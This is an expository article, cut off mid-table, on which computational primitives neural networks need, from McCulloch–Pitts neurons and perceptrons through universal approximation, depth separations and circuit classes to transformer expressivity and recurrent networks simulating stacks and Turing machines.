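# Which computational primitives a neural network needs for a given class of computation

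## What it means to say that a network can compute something

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. Training changes the weights gradually until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but it cannot supply what the network's design lacks. To carry out a computation, a network needs the right operations, enough memory and enough successive steps. These are its computational primitives, and examples include a type of gate, a look-up into earlier text, a unit of memory and one further step. Since the 1940s, mathematicians and computer scientists have been working out which primitives suffice for which computations. They began with idealised nerve cells, and most recent results concern the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all large language models. The results bear on how much such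 a model could compute internally before it produces any readable text.

### Existence, training and the deployed system

"This network can compute that function" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. A claim of expressivity means that some setting of the weights makes the network compute the function. A claim of learnability means that training on a feasible amount of data finds such a setting. A claim about a deployed system covers only one set of weights, with one training history, under the prompts that users actually give it. Training cannot find weights that do not exist, which is why *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, calls expressivity a prerequisite for trainability.

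The answers can differ even for simple tasks. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) derived predictions for 19 tasks from seven theories of transformers. They compared these predictions with the performance of small transformers trained from scratch and of five pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. One task, majority, asks whether more than half of a string of bits are 1s. Small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 bits still solved it at 256 bits, but no pretrained model solved it at 128. Another task presents a graph, a set of points with links between some of them, and asks whether a particular link exists. Pretrained models could do this, but the small transformers failed when they received feedback only on the final answer. They learned the task when they received feedback on every link.

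An impossibility result about expressivity covers every setting of the weights, and therefore every data set and training method, but only under the theorem's assumptions. A theorem about a network that answers in a single pass does not carry over to the same network when it may write out intermediate steps. Most such theorems also concern all input lengths at once, so they rule out one network that is right at every length. For any single length, as Altabaa and colleagues point out, a large enough network could simply store a table of answers. Strobl and colleagues defend the convention of covering all lengths, arguing that a cap would erase many of the distinctions between classes of problems and that the caps in real systems keep rising. Some predicted failures also occur on short inputs. In one experiment that they cite, transformers failed to learn parity (whether a string contains an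 odd number of 1s) on strings of 2 to 50 bits. These theorems count a network as failing if it gives even one wrong answer, so an impossibility result is compatible with a network that gets nearly all inputs right.

A possibility result supports weaker conclusions than an impossibility result, because it shows that suitable weights exist, often chosen by hand, but not whether training would find weights close to them. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy. Even a correct prediction of failure can rest on the wrong reason. Their small transformers failed at parity, as several theories of expressivity had implied, but they failed even on their 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, where accuracy stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent. There are only 256 different eight-bit strings, so a stored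 table of answers would have been enough, and the researchers suspect that the obstacle lay in training.

### One pass through a transformer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the transformer in the form that most proofs use. The input is a sequence of n tokens, which in practice are words or pieces of words. The embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The network then holds one vector for each position, and every layer updates all n of them.

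A layer begins with attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. For each position i, the layer multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices, which yields a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m,  αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₜ exp(sᵢₜ),  yᵢ = W Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where m is the number of entries in a key and W is a fourth weight matrix. The score sᵢⱼ is high when the query at position i matches the key at position j. The formula in the middle, the softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output yᵢ is a weighted average of the values, passed through W. If one score towers over the rest, attention amounts to looking up a single position; if all scores are equal, it takes a plain average. A layer runs several of these attention heads side by side and adds up their outputs. In a language model, a position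 can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, sets every negative number to zero (the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z)), and applies a second matrix and more constants. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the existing vector. This running sum, called the residual vector, carries intermediate results from early layers to later ones. Real transformers also rescale the vectors. Many proofs omit this step, although Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that how one models it can drastically change expressivity.

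After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one token, which completes a single pass. To produce more text, the network appends the new token to its input and runs again. Within a pass, each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a text ten times as long gives the network ten times as many vectors to work with but no additional layers.

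### Operations, representation and serial steps

Theorists vary these resources one by one. Some resources determine what the network can do in one step. For example, softmax attention can average over the whole input, whereas the simplified "hard" attention used in some proofs only picks out a single position. Other resources determine how much the network can represent. These are its width (roughly how many numbers it keeps at each position), its precision (the number of bits per number), and the size of any separate memory. The last resource is the number of serial steps, which are operations that each need the result of the one before. The number of layers fixes this for a single pass, but a model that writes intermediate text and reads it back gains another pass with every token.

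These resources depend on one another. To average over n positions, attention must give each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at a fixed number of bits once n is large enough. Many proofs therefore let the precision grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of bits. One resource can also replace another. If the width may grow with the input, attention can gather the entire input at one position, where the feed-forward network can do the rest of the computation, and extra layers lose their advantage. A theorem about depth is therefore informative only if it bounds width and precision.

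### Circuits and the classes of problems they solve

The measures of such resources come from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the circuits needed to solve them. A circuit is a network of gates without loops that takes n bits as input. Each gate computes a simple function of the values it receives, and one gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its fan-in is the largest number of inputs that any gate takes. Because gates that do not depend on each other can work simultaneously, depth measures time on an ideal parallel machine. It corresponds to the number of layers in a neural network.

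A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity theorists usually require the family to be uniform, which means that a simple procedure can produce the right circuit from n. Without this requirement, a circuit family can answer even yes-or-no questions about whole numbers that no computer program can decide. Strobl and colleagues show this by writing the number n as a string of n 1s. There is only one such string of each length, so the circuit for length n just needs the correct answer built in.

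The table lists the classes that matter most for neural networks. Each class contains the one above it. "Polynomial" means that a quantity grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and "constant" means that it does not grow with n.

| Class | What solves its problems | Strictly larger than the class above? |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR may take any number of inputs | (smallest class listed) |
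| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Yes, by proof |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, with at most two inputs per gate | Conjecture |
| L (logarithmic space) | An ordinary computer whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of n: enough to store positions in the input, but not a copy of it | Conjecture |
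| P | An ordinary computer in a polynomial number of steps | Conjecture |

Adding majority gates lets constant-depth circuits sort, multiply and divide numbers. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, and the same holds for majority, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Most researchers believe that the later inclusions are also strict, but nobody has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 could even equal P.

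### Parity, and permutations of five objects

Two problems recur throughout this literature. The first is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 contains three 1s, so its parity is 1. Changing any one bit changes the parity. A machine that reads the string from left to right needs to store only one bit, which it flips at every 1. On 10110, the stored bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. A circuit can instead combine neighbouring bits in parallel. In the first round, 1 and 0 give 1, 1 and 1 give 0, and the last 0 is carried over. In the second, 1 and 0 give 1. In the third, that 1 and the carried 0 give 1. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the string's length, which places parity in NC1. A circuit whose gates can count needs only constant depth.

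The other problem is the composition of permutations. Five objects stand in a row, a list of instructions rearranges them, and the task is to find the final order or, in the yes-or-no version, to decide whether every object ends where it began. Suppose that the objects are A, B, C, D and E, and that the list is "swap the first two, move the first to the end", given twice:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
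|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the first to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the first two | C A D E B |
| Move the first to the end | A D E B C |

Doing both swaps first and then both moves uses the same four instructions but gives C D E A B. Counting how often each instruction occurs is therefore not enough to determine the final order of the objects. Parity is the same problem with two objects instead of five. Each 1 swaps them and each 0 leaves them alone, and the order of these instructions doesn't matter.

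A machine that follows the list one instruction at a time can solve this easily, because it only has to remember which of the 120 possible orders the five objects are in. A parallel machine can merge neighbouring instructions. In the example, a swap followed by a move amounts to "move the second object to the end", and applying that twice gives the result. Repeated merging takes a logarithmic number of rounds, so this problem is also in NC1. It is not known whether constant depth could suffice. More generally, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), NC1 contains every language that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and it is an open question whether TC0 does.

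David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and that AC0 circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. His proof makes a list of permutations imitate a logical formula. It uses two permutations, γ and δ, that give different results when applied in different orders. To test whether conditions A and B both hold, the list includes γ if A holds, then δ if B holds, then the reverse of γ if A holds, then the reverse of δ if B holds. These cancel out unless both conditions hold, in which case a net permutation remains. With five objects, one can choose γ and δ so that this net permutation can itself serve as a building block in a larger formula, at every level of nesting. Each level makes the list at most four times as long, so a formula of logarithmic depth yields a list of polynomial length. With four or fewer objects,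 the net permutations vanish after a few levels, so the construction fails.

### How the proofs work

The most direct way to show that a network can compute something is to write down weights that compute it. For example, an attention head and a feed-forward network can compute majority, which is whether more than half the bits in a string are 1. The head's query and key matrices are zero, so all scores are equal, and the value at each position is the bit itself. On the string 10110, the head at the last position gives each bit a weight of 1/5 and returns 3/5. The feed-forward network then checks whether this number exceeds 1/2. The same weights work for any length at which the precision is high enough to distinguish the average from 1/2. Researchers have built a small programming language, C-RASP, on this kind of counting, and its programs translate directly into transformer weights.

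Such a construction proves expressivity but not learnability, which needs a separate proof. For example, several groups had shown that transformers could compose permutations if they wrote out the intermediate states. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) then proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds weights that do this in a one-layer transformer.

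To show what a network cannot compute, researchers usually simulate it with a circuit. They design a small circuit for the arithmetic of each component and join these circuits together. If the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. Researchers have shown in this way that TC0 circuits can simulate transformers with logarithmic precision. Such a result is called an upper bound on what the network can compute, while constructing a network by hand gives a lower bound. A network may not be able to compute everything within its upper bound. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) gives the example of strings that consist of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s. Uniform TC0 circuits can recognise these strings, but transformer encoders (transformers in which every position can draw on all the others) cannot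 with fixed precision.

Once researchers have shown that a class of circuits can simulate a network, they can apply lower bounds from complexity theory, which are proofs that a problem needs at least certain resources. No network that AC0 circuits can simulate can compute parity for inputs of every length, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. The argument that no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compose permutations in a single pass does depend on one, that TC0 is smaller than NC1. If such a transformer existed, a family of TC0 circuits could simulate it, and by Barrington's theorem TC0 would then contain every problem in NC1, making the two classes equal.

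Removing the conjecture would take a breakthrough in mathematics. For uniform circuits, Strobl and colleagues list one problem that provably lies outside TC0, which is computing the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute. For non-uniform circuits, nobody has proved that any explicit function lies outside TC0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains why studying neural networks does not avoid this difficulty. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches a set value. If z is the sum minus that value, and all the numbers are integers, then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 when z is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU units can replace the gate. A proof that some explicit yes-or-no function needs ever more layers as the input grows, in ReLU networks of polynomial size, would therefore also show that the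 function lies outside TC0.

For general circuits, which have no limit on depth, the known lower bounds on size for comparable explicit problems had long been only linear in n. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, reports that two researchers noticed a slightly stronger bound for checking a list for duplicates in an OpenAI preprint of November 2026. Independent specialists have yet to verify the bound.

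Conjectures in this field can also turn out to be false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an interview with three complexity theorists, covers announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Hundreds of studies rely on this hypothesis, which holds that for some problems no method does much better than trying nearly every possible answer. The three theorists are helping to organise an independent review. Disproving the hypothesis would not disprove the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different.

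## Threshold units, hidden layers and depth, 1943 to 2017

### Neurons as logical gates

Threshold gates began as a model of nerve cells. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active at once, unless an inhibitory input is also active. Each connection delays the signal by one time step, and the wiring never changes.

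McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network of such neurons can detect any condition that combines statements about earlier inputs with "and", "or" and "and not". They illustrated this with an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for only a moment feels hot. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired at both preceding steps. Chains of neurons supply the delays. This theorem concerns networks without loops; they treated networks with loops, the forerunners of recurrent networks, separately.

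Their neurons could not compute a condition that is true when every input is off, because nothing would excite the last neuron. Modern threshold gates can compute such conditions. For example, a gate with one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 computes NOT, since it outputs 1 only when its input is 0. Two layers of such gates can therefore compute any Boolean function, meaning any function from n bits to one bit. The first layer has one gate for each input string on which the function is 1. For the string 101, that gate tests whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ reaches 2, which happens only for that string. A final gate with threshold 1 outputs 1 if any first-layer gate does, but the first layer may need close to 2ⁿ gates.

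### What a perceptron cannot compute

A single threshold gate cannot compute even exclusive-or, the parity of two bits. Suppose that it could, with weights α and β and threshold θ. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes an inequality:

| Input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | α ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | β ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | α + β < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives α + β ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, which contradicts the last condition.

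Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, worked through these inequalities for the opposite function, which is 1 when the two bits agree, and remarked that the method is hard to extend to many inputs. They were studying the perceptron, a pattern-recognition machine invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A first layer of fixed units takes points of an image as input, and one threshold gate takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Researchers already knew that the perceptron's training procedure finds suitable weights for this last gate whenever they exist, but nobody had worked out for which patterns they exist.

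Minsky and Papert measured the difficulty of a pattern by its order, the smallest k for which a perceptron can recognise the pattern with first-layer units that each examine at most k points. Convexity has order at most 3. The perceptron needs one unit for each pair of points, which fires if both points belong to the figure and their midpoint does not, and the figure is convex if no unit fires. The pattern "exactly M points are on" has order 2 for any M.

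Minsky and Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that parity of n inputs has order n, so at least one unit must receive all n inputs.

1. Any unit that examines k points is a weighted sum of ANDs of at most k points each. Exclusive-or, for example, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The whole perceptron therefore reduces to a weighted sum of ANDs and a threshold.
2. Reordering the inputs does not change their parity. One can therefore average the weights over all orderings, after which all ANDs of j inputs have the same weight.
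3. If t inputs are on, the number of ANDs of j inputs that equal 1 is t(t − 1)…(t − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial of degree j in t. The weighted sum is then a polynomial in t of degree at most k.
4. This polynomial must lie below the threshold at t = 0, above it at t = 1, below it at t = 2, and so on up to t = n. It crosses the threshold n times, and a polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times. Therefore k is at least n.

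The weights are also a problem. Suppose the first layer consists of ANDs, and the weighted sum of their outputs must exceed 2 when an odd number of inputs are on and fall below 0 when an even number are. The AND of all n inputs then needs a weight larger than 2ⁿ in absolute value. Minsky and Papert calculated that storing all the weights would take more memory than storing a list of the patterns.

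Connectedness, meaning that a path inside the figure joins any two of its points, also has unbounded order. Combining two conditions of order 1 can produce unbounded order too. If a property requires that more points are on in region A than in region C, and that more are on in region B than in region C, its order grows without limit as the regions grow. Minsky and Papert wanted to know how serial and parallel computation trade off against each other, and they suspected that deciding connectedness in parallel would take a very large amount of computation. Their 1969 book describes a machine that moves over the image step by step and decides connectedness while storing only two locations.

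### Parity with a hidden layer

The theorem on parity limits how many inputs each first-layer unit examines. If every unit may examine all n inputs, a small network suffices. It has one hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output, with n threshold gates. Gate k fires when at least k inputs are on. The output gate adds the results with alternating signs and fires if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … reaches 1. On the string 1011, which contains three 1s, the network computes the following:

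| Hidden gate | Fires when | Value on 1011 | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | at least 1 input is on | 1 | +1 |
| h₂ | at least 2 inputs are on | 1 | −1 |
| h₃ | at least 3 inputs are on | 1 | +1 |
| h₄ | all 4 inputs are on | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 1, so the output gate fires and the parity is odd. If the 0 were also a 1, h₄ would contribute −1 and the sum would be 0.

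Minsky and Papert's paper already contains the general formula. If f(t) is any function of the number t of active inputs, then

f(t) = f(0) + Σₖ [f(k) − f(k − 1)] · hₖ

where k runs from 1 to n. For parity, the term in brackets alternates between 1 and −1. The network has n + 1 gates, all its weights are 1 or −1, and it has about n² connections. The obstacle for the perceptron was therefore the number of inputs per unit, and neither the number of units nor a second layer as such. Rosenblatt's procedure trained only the last gate, however, and whether training can find such a hidden layer is a separate matter that has proved difficult for parity.

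### Universal approximation

By the late 1980s, researchers were training hidden layers, usually with smooth units instead of gates that jump from 0 to 1. A typical unit applies a sigmoid function σ, which rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. A network with one hidden layer of m such units computes

G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where x is a list of d numbers and j runs from 1 to m. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that these sums can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube, where each input lies between 0 and 1. For any such function f and any margin ε > 0, some choice of m and the weights keeps G(x) within ε of f(x) at every point of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, obtained a similar result for any non-decreasing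 function that rises from 0 to 1, even with jumps. They also covered discontinuous target functions, for which the network may be wrong on a small fraction of inputs.

A sum of "bumps" shows why the theorem is plausible. With one input x, the interval from 0 to 1 can be cut into pieces so short that f hardly changes within any of them. A sigmoid unit with a very large weight acts almost like a threshold gate that switches on at some point a. Subtracting a second unit that switches on at b leaves a bump that is about 1 between a and b and about 0 elsewhere. The network adds up one bump for each piece, multiplied by the value of f there. At a boundary, one bump fades out as the next fades in, so the sum moves smoothly between the two values and stays close to f. Each boundary needs only one unit, weighted by the change in f from one piece to the next, which is the same formula as for parity.

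With several inputs, one can divide the cube into small cells and use a second hidden layer to detect when all the conditions for a given cell hold. Cybenko, and Hornik and colleagues, showed by less direct arguments that the second layer is unnecessary. Cybenko argued by contradiction. If the sums could not come close to every continuous function, then by a standard theorem of analysis one could assign positive and negative weight to the points of the cube, not zero everywhere, so that every sigmoid unit averages to zero. He proved that no such assignment exists. The proof does not give the network's weights or an estimate of m.

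Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under mild regularity assumptions, networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if their activation function, the function each unit applies to its weighted sum, is not a polynomial. Polynomial activations fail because they limit the degree of what the network can compute. If the activation is a polynomial of degree 3, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the inputs, and so does any sum of units, however many there are. ReLU is not a polynomial, so it meets the condition.

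### How many units it takes

If f has one input and slope at most C, a hidden layer of about C/ε ReLU units is enough for an error of ε, according to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021). In the construction from cells, however, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 divisions along each of ten inputs, there are 10²⁰ cells.

Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that some functions avoid this explosion. Any reasonable function is a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier transform F(ω) gives the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Barron defined C = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω, which is large if the function contains strong waves of high frequency. When C is finite, some network with m sigmoid units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/m on a ball of radius r. This is because such a function is an average over infinitely many sigmoid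 units of bounded size. As in an opinion poll, averaging a random sample of m of them gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/m. This rate does not depend on the number of inputs, but C can grow exponentially with that number.

A counting argument shows that most Boolean functions need a very large number of threshold gates. There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n bits, but a threshold gate with n inputs can compute at most about 2^(n²) of them. A network with s hidden threshold gates and one output gate can therefore compute at most 2^(sn² + s²) different functions. To cover all Boolean functions of 100 bits, s would have to be about 10¹⁵. Cybenko, who placed no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, had suspected something similar for continuous functions. He wrote that most approximation problems would probably require "astronomical numbers of terms".

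The theorems also do not establish that training finds the weights. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. That is correct, but these causes cover nearly everything that can go wrong in practice. The theorems assume a fixed number of inputs confined to a bounded region, so they do not apply to a task such as parity on strings of every length, where one rule must work on inputs longer than any in the training data.

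Even the number of units is a meaningful measure only if one also restricts the kind of unit. Using a specially designed activation function, Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) showed that networks of fixed size can approximate any continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy. Their networks have depth 11 and width 36d(2d + 1), which is 108 for one input. A network of fixed size can compute only finitely many functions if its weights have a fixed number of digits, so greater accuracy in these networks requires more digits in the weights.

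### Depth in Boolean circuits

Complexity theorists were the first to prove that adding layers can save an exponential number of units. Furst, Saxe and Sipser's proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity fixes most of the inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs then almost certainly receives a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs a 1, so both become constant. The surviving gates near the input depend on only a few free inputs. One can rewrite an OR of such small ANDs as an AND of small ORs without much growth, and these ANDs then merge with the layer of ANDs above them, which removes a layer from the circuit. After a constant number of rounds, fixing a few more inputs makes the whole circuit constant while other inputs are still free. Parity cannot become constant while any input is free, because flipping that input changes it.

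In 1986, Johan Håstad sharpened the result by proving that a circuit of depth D made of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least about 2 to the power c·n^(1/(D−1)) gates to compute the parity of n inputs, where c is a positive constant. Each additional layer reduces the exponent, but at any fixed depth the size still grows faster than every polynomial.

Parity on 100 bits shows how much depth and the type of gate matter. In an OR of ANDs, each AND must take all 100 bits as input, because otherwise it would output 1 for two strings that differ in one bit and so have opposite parities. The circuit therefore needs one AND for each of the 2⁹⁹ strings with an odd number of 1s. A circuit with one more layer can split the bits into ten blocks of ten. Computing each block's parity and its opposite takes 10,240 OR gates, whose outputs feed 512 ANDs and then a final OR.

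| Gates (inputs may be negated) | Depth | Number of gates for the parity of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AND and OR | 2 | about 6 × 10²⁹ are necessary |
| AND and OR | 3 | 10,753 are enough |
| Threshold | 2 | 101 are enough |

András Hajnal and four colleagues proved in 1987 that added depth can also reduce the number of gates a threshold circuit needs. Their example was the inner product modulo 2, which is 1 if the number of positions at which two n-bit strings both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. A three-layer circuit can compute it with n AND gates that find these positions, n gates that count them, and an output gate that takes the alternating sum of the counting gates' outputs. A two-layer circuit whose weights grow at most polynomially with n needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with n.

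The proof starts from the output gate, whose weighted sum must be larger when the answer is 1 than when it is 0. At least one hidden gate must therefore fire noticeably more or less often on inputs with answer 1 than on inputs with answer 0. If there are few hidden gates and the weights are small, this difference cannot be tiny. But the sum in a hidden gate is a part that depends on x plus a part that depends on y, and with small weights each part takes few different values. The inputs on which the gate fires therefore fall into a small number of blocks, each of which pairs every string x from one set with every string y from another. In any large block, the inner product is odd almost exactly as often as it is even. Each hidden gate therefore fires almost equally often for both answers, so computing the inner product takes exponentially many of them. The argument depends on the bound on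 the weights, because with very large weights the sums take so many values that there are too many blocks.

### Depth with real-valued inputs

For networks that work with real numbers, Matus Telgarsky found a simple function that becomes exponentially complicated with depth. The starting point is the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it with three ReLU units:

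m(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½))

Feeding the output into another copy of the same three units produces two peaks. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first copy's output falls back to 0, and the second copy traces another tent. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), Telgarsky shows that k copies produce 2^(k−1) peaks, and so 2ᵏ straight pieces. Twenty copies use 60 ReLU units and produce 1,048,576 pieces.

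A shallow network needs many more units to produce the same number of pieces, because adding functions increases the number of pieces slowly. If f has p pieces and g has q, their sum has at most p + q, whereas composing them can give as many as pq. In a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one kink, so matching the function above exactly takes more than a million units. Telgarsky's earlier *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows that l layers of m ReLU units can produce at most (2m)ˡ pieces, so two layers would need at least 512 units each.

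Allowing approximation doesn't help the shallow network much either. A function with p straight pieces crosses the height ½ at most 2p − 1 times, while the sawtooth crosses it twice per peak. Between its own crossings, the shallow network stays on one side of ½ while the sawtooth swings back and forth, so it is on the wrong side about half the time. Telgarsky's general theorem is that for every k, there is a network with on the order of k³ layers and units that a network of at most k layers cannot approximate well unless its number of units is exponential in k. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the theorem also covers some convolutional networks and boosted decision trees.

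A comparable theorem about an explicit yes-or-no function of bits would place that function outside TC0, which is hard to prove. The sawtooth theorem avoids this difficulty because the sawtooth's input is one real number with many digits. Write x in binary as 0.b₁b₂b₃… The tent map deletes the first digit and, if that digit was 1, flips all the others. After k copies, the remaining digits are bₖ₊₁, bₖ₊₂, …, each flipped if bₖ was 1. A network that received the digits as separate inputs could compute all of this in constant depth. The shallow network needs so many units because it has to extract a digit far behind the point. If a network stores x with only 16 digits after the point, using many more than 16 copies gains nothing.

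The effect also depends on the exact weights. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) studies how the weights of the repeated block affect the number of oscillations a network can represent. In an example from *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), halving the height of the tent keeps the output of the first copy at or below ½, so every later copy leaves it unchanged and any number of copies still gives a single tent. The same paper argues that the advantage of depth for the sawtooth disappears if one compares networks by a norm, which measures the size of the weights, instead of by the number of units. The sawtooth's norm grows exponentially with the number of copies at every depth. Telgarsky's theorem therefore establishes that depth reduces the number of units needed, but not that it reduces every resource.

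Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), separated networks with one and two hidden layers using a function that does not need repeated composition. Its value depends only on the input's distance from the origin. In a network with two hidden layers, the first approximates the square of each of the d inputs, and the second approximates the function's value from the sum of these squares. The width needed grows only polynomially with d. With one hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially, even for a fixed level of accuracy and with weights of any size. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* gives a version of the theorem for ReLU, sigmoid and threshold units.

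The proof uses Fourier transforms again. A unit in a single hidden layer responds only to position along one direction, so all the waves in its output run along that direction. Eldan and Shamir's function contains waves in all directions equally. In high dimensions, even a large number of units covers only an exponentially small share of the directions, so the network cannot approximate most of the function.

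Depth cannot replace width entirely. Zhou Lu and colleagues proved in 2017 that ReLU networks with n + 4 units per layer can approximate any integrable function of n inputs, given enough layers. With n or fewer units per layer, some functions cannot be approximated at any depth. Each layer needs enough units to pass on the information about the n inputs that later layers use, and to hold partial results.

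## Recurrence and memory, 1956 to 2026

In a network without loops, the design fixes the number of serial steps before any input arrives. A recurrent network instead applies the same small network to each symbol of the input in turn and carries a state, which is a list of numbers, from each step to the next:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the symbol at step t, and F is the same function at every step. One set of weights can therefore work on strings of any length, and the number of serial steps grows with the string's length. The problems the network can solve depend on how much information the state holds and which updates F can make.

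### Finite automata and regular languages

In 1956, the logician Stephen Kleene proved that recurrent networks (networks with loops) of finitely many threshold units recognise exactly the regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Kleene also showed that one can build every regular language from single symbols by choosing between alternatives, joining strings end to end, and repeating.

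A network of N threshold units is a finite automaton, because each unit is either on or off and the network therefore has at most 2ᴺ states. Conversely, a network can imitate any finite automaton with one unit for each combination of state and symbol. The unit for state q and symbol a receives a 1 if the current symbol is a, and another 1 if the unit that fired at the preceding step represents a combination that leads to q. It fires if the total reaches 2. Parity needs four such units and a start signal. On the string 10110, the units that fire are (even, 1), (odd, 0), (odd, 1), (even, 1) and (odd, 0). The last leaves the automaton in the odd state, which is correct because the string contains three 1s.

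The number of states also limits which strings a network can recognise. To recognise strings of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, a network must distinguish every possible number of 0s. A network of N binary units has only 2ᴺ states, so at least two of the numbers from 0 to 2ᴺ lead to the same state, and the network cannot tell them apart after that.

### A stack in a single number

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, consists of a finite automaton and an unlimited tape. It reads and writes one cell at a time, then moves to a neighbouring cell. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) proves that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine if its units have graded outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs 0 if z is negative, z if it is between 0 and 1, and 1 if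 it is larger. All weights are rational, and the digits of the units' values store the contents of the tape.

The simulation in the 1991 proof stores only counts, which makes it exponentially slower than the machine, as Siegelmann and Sontag later noted. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) gives a faster version. It divides the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks. A stack is a list that allows access only to its top item, so one can read that item, pop it off, or push a new one on top. When the machine moves right, the simulation pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one.

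A single number q between 0 and 1 represents a stack of bits. In base 4, q has one digit after the point for each bit, starting from the top of the stack. The digit 1 stands for the bit 0, and the digit 3 for the bit 1. An empty stack is q = 0. The operations are then:

- Push bit b: replace q by q/4 + b/2 + 1/4
- Read the top bit: σ(4q − 2)
- Test whether the stack contains anything: σ(4q), which is 1 if it does and 0 if it is empty
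- Pop bit b: replace q by 4q − 2b − 1

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, and adding 1/4 or 3/4 fills the first place. The table shows a network pushing the bits 1, 1 and 0 and then retrieving them.

| Operation | Calculation | New q | In base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
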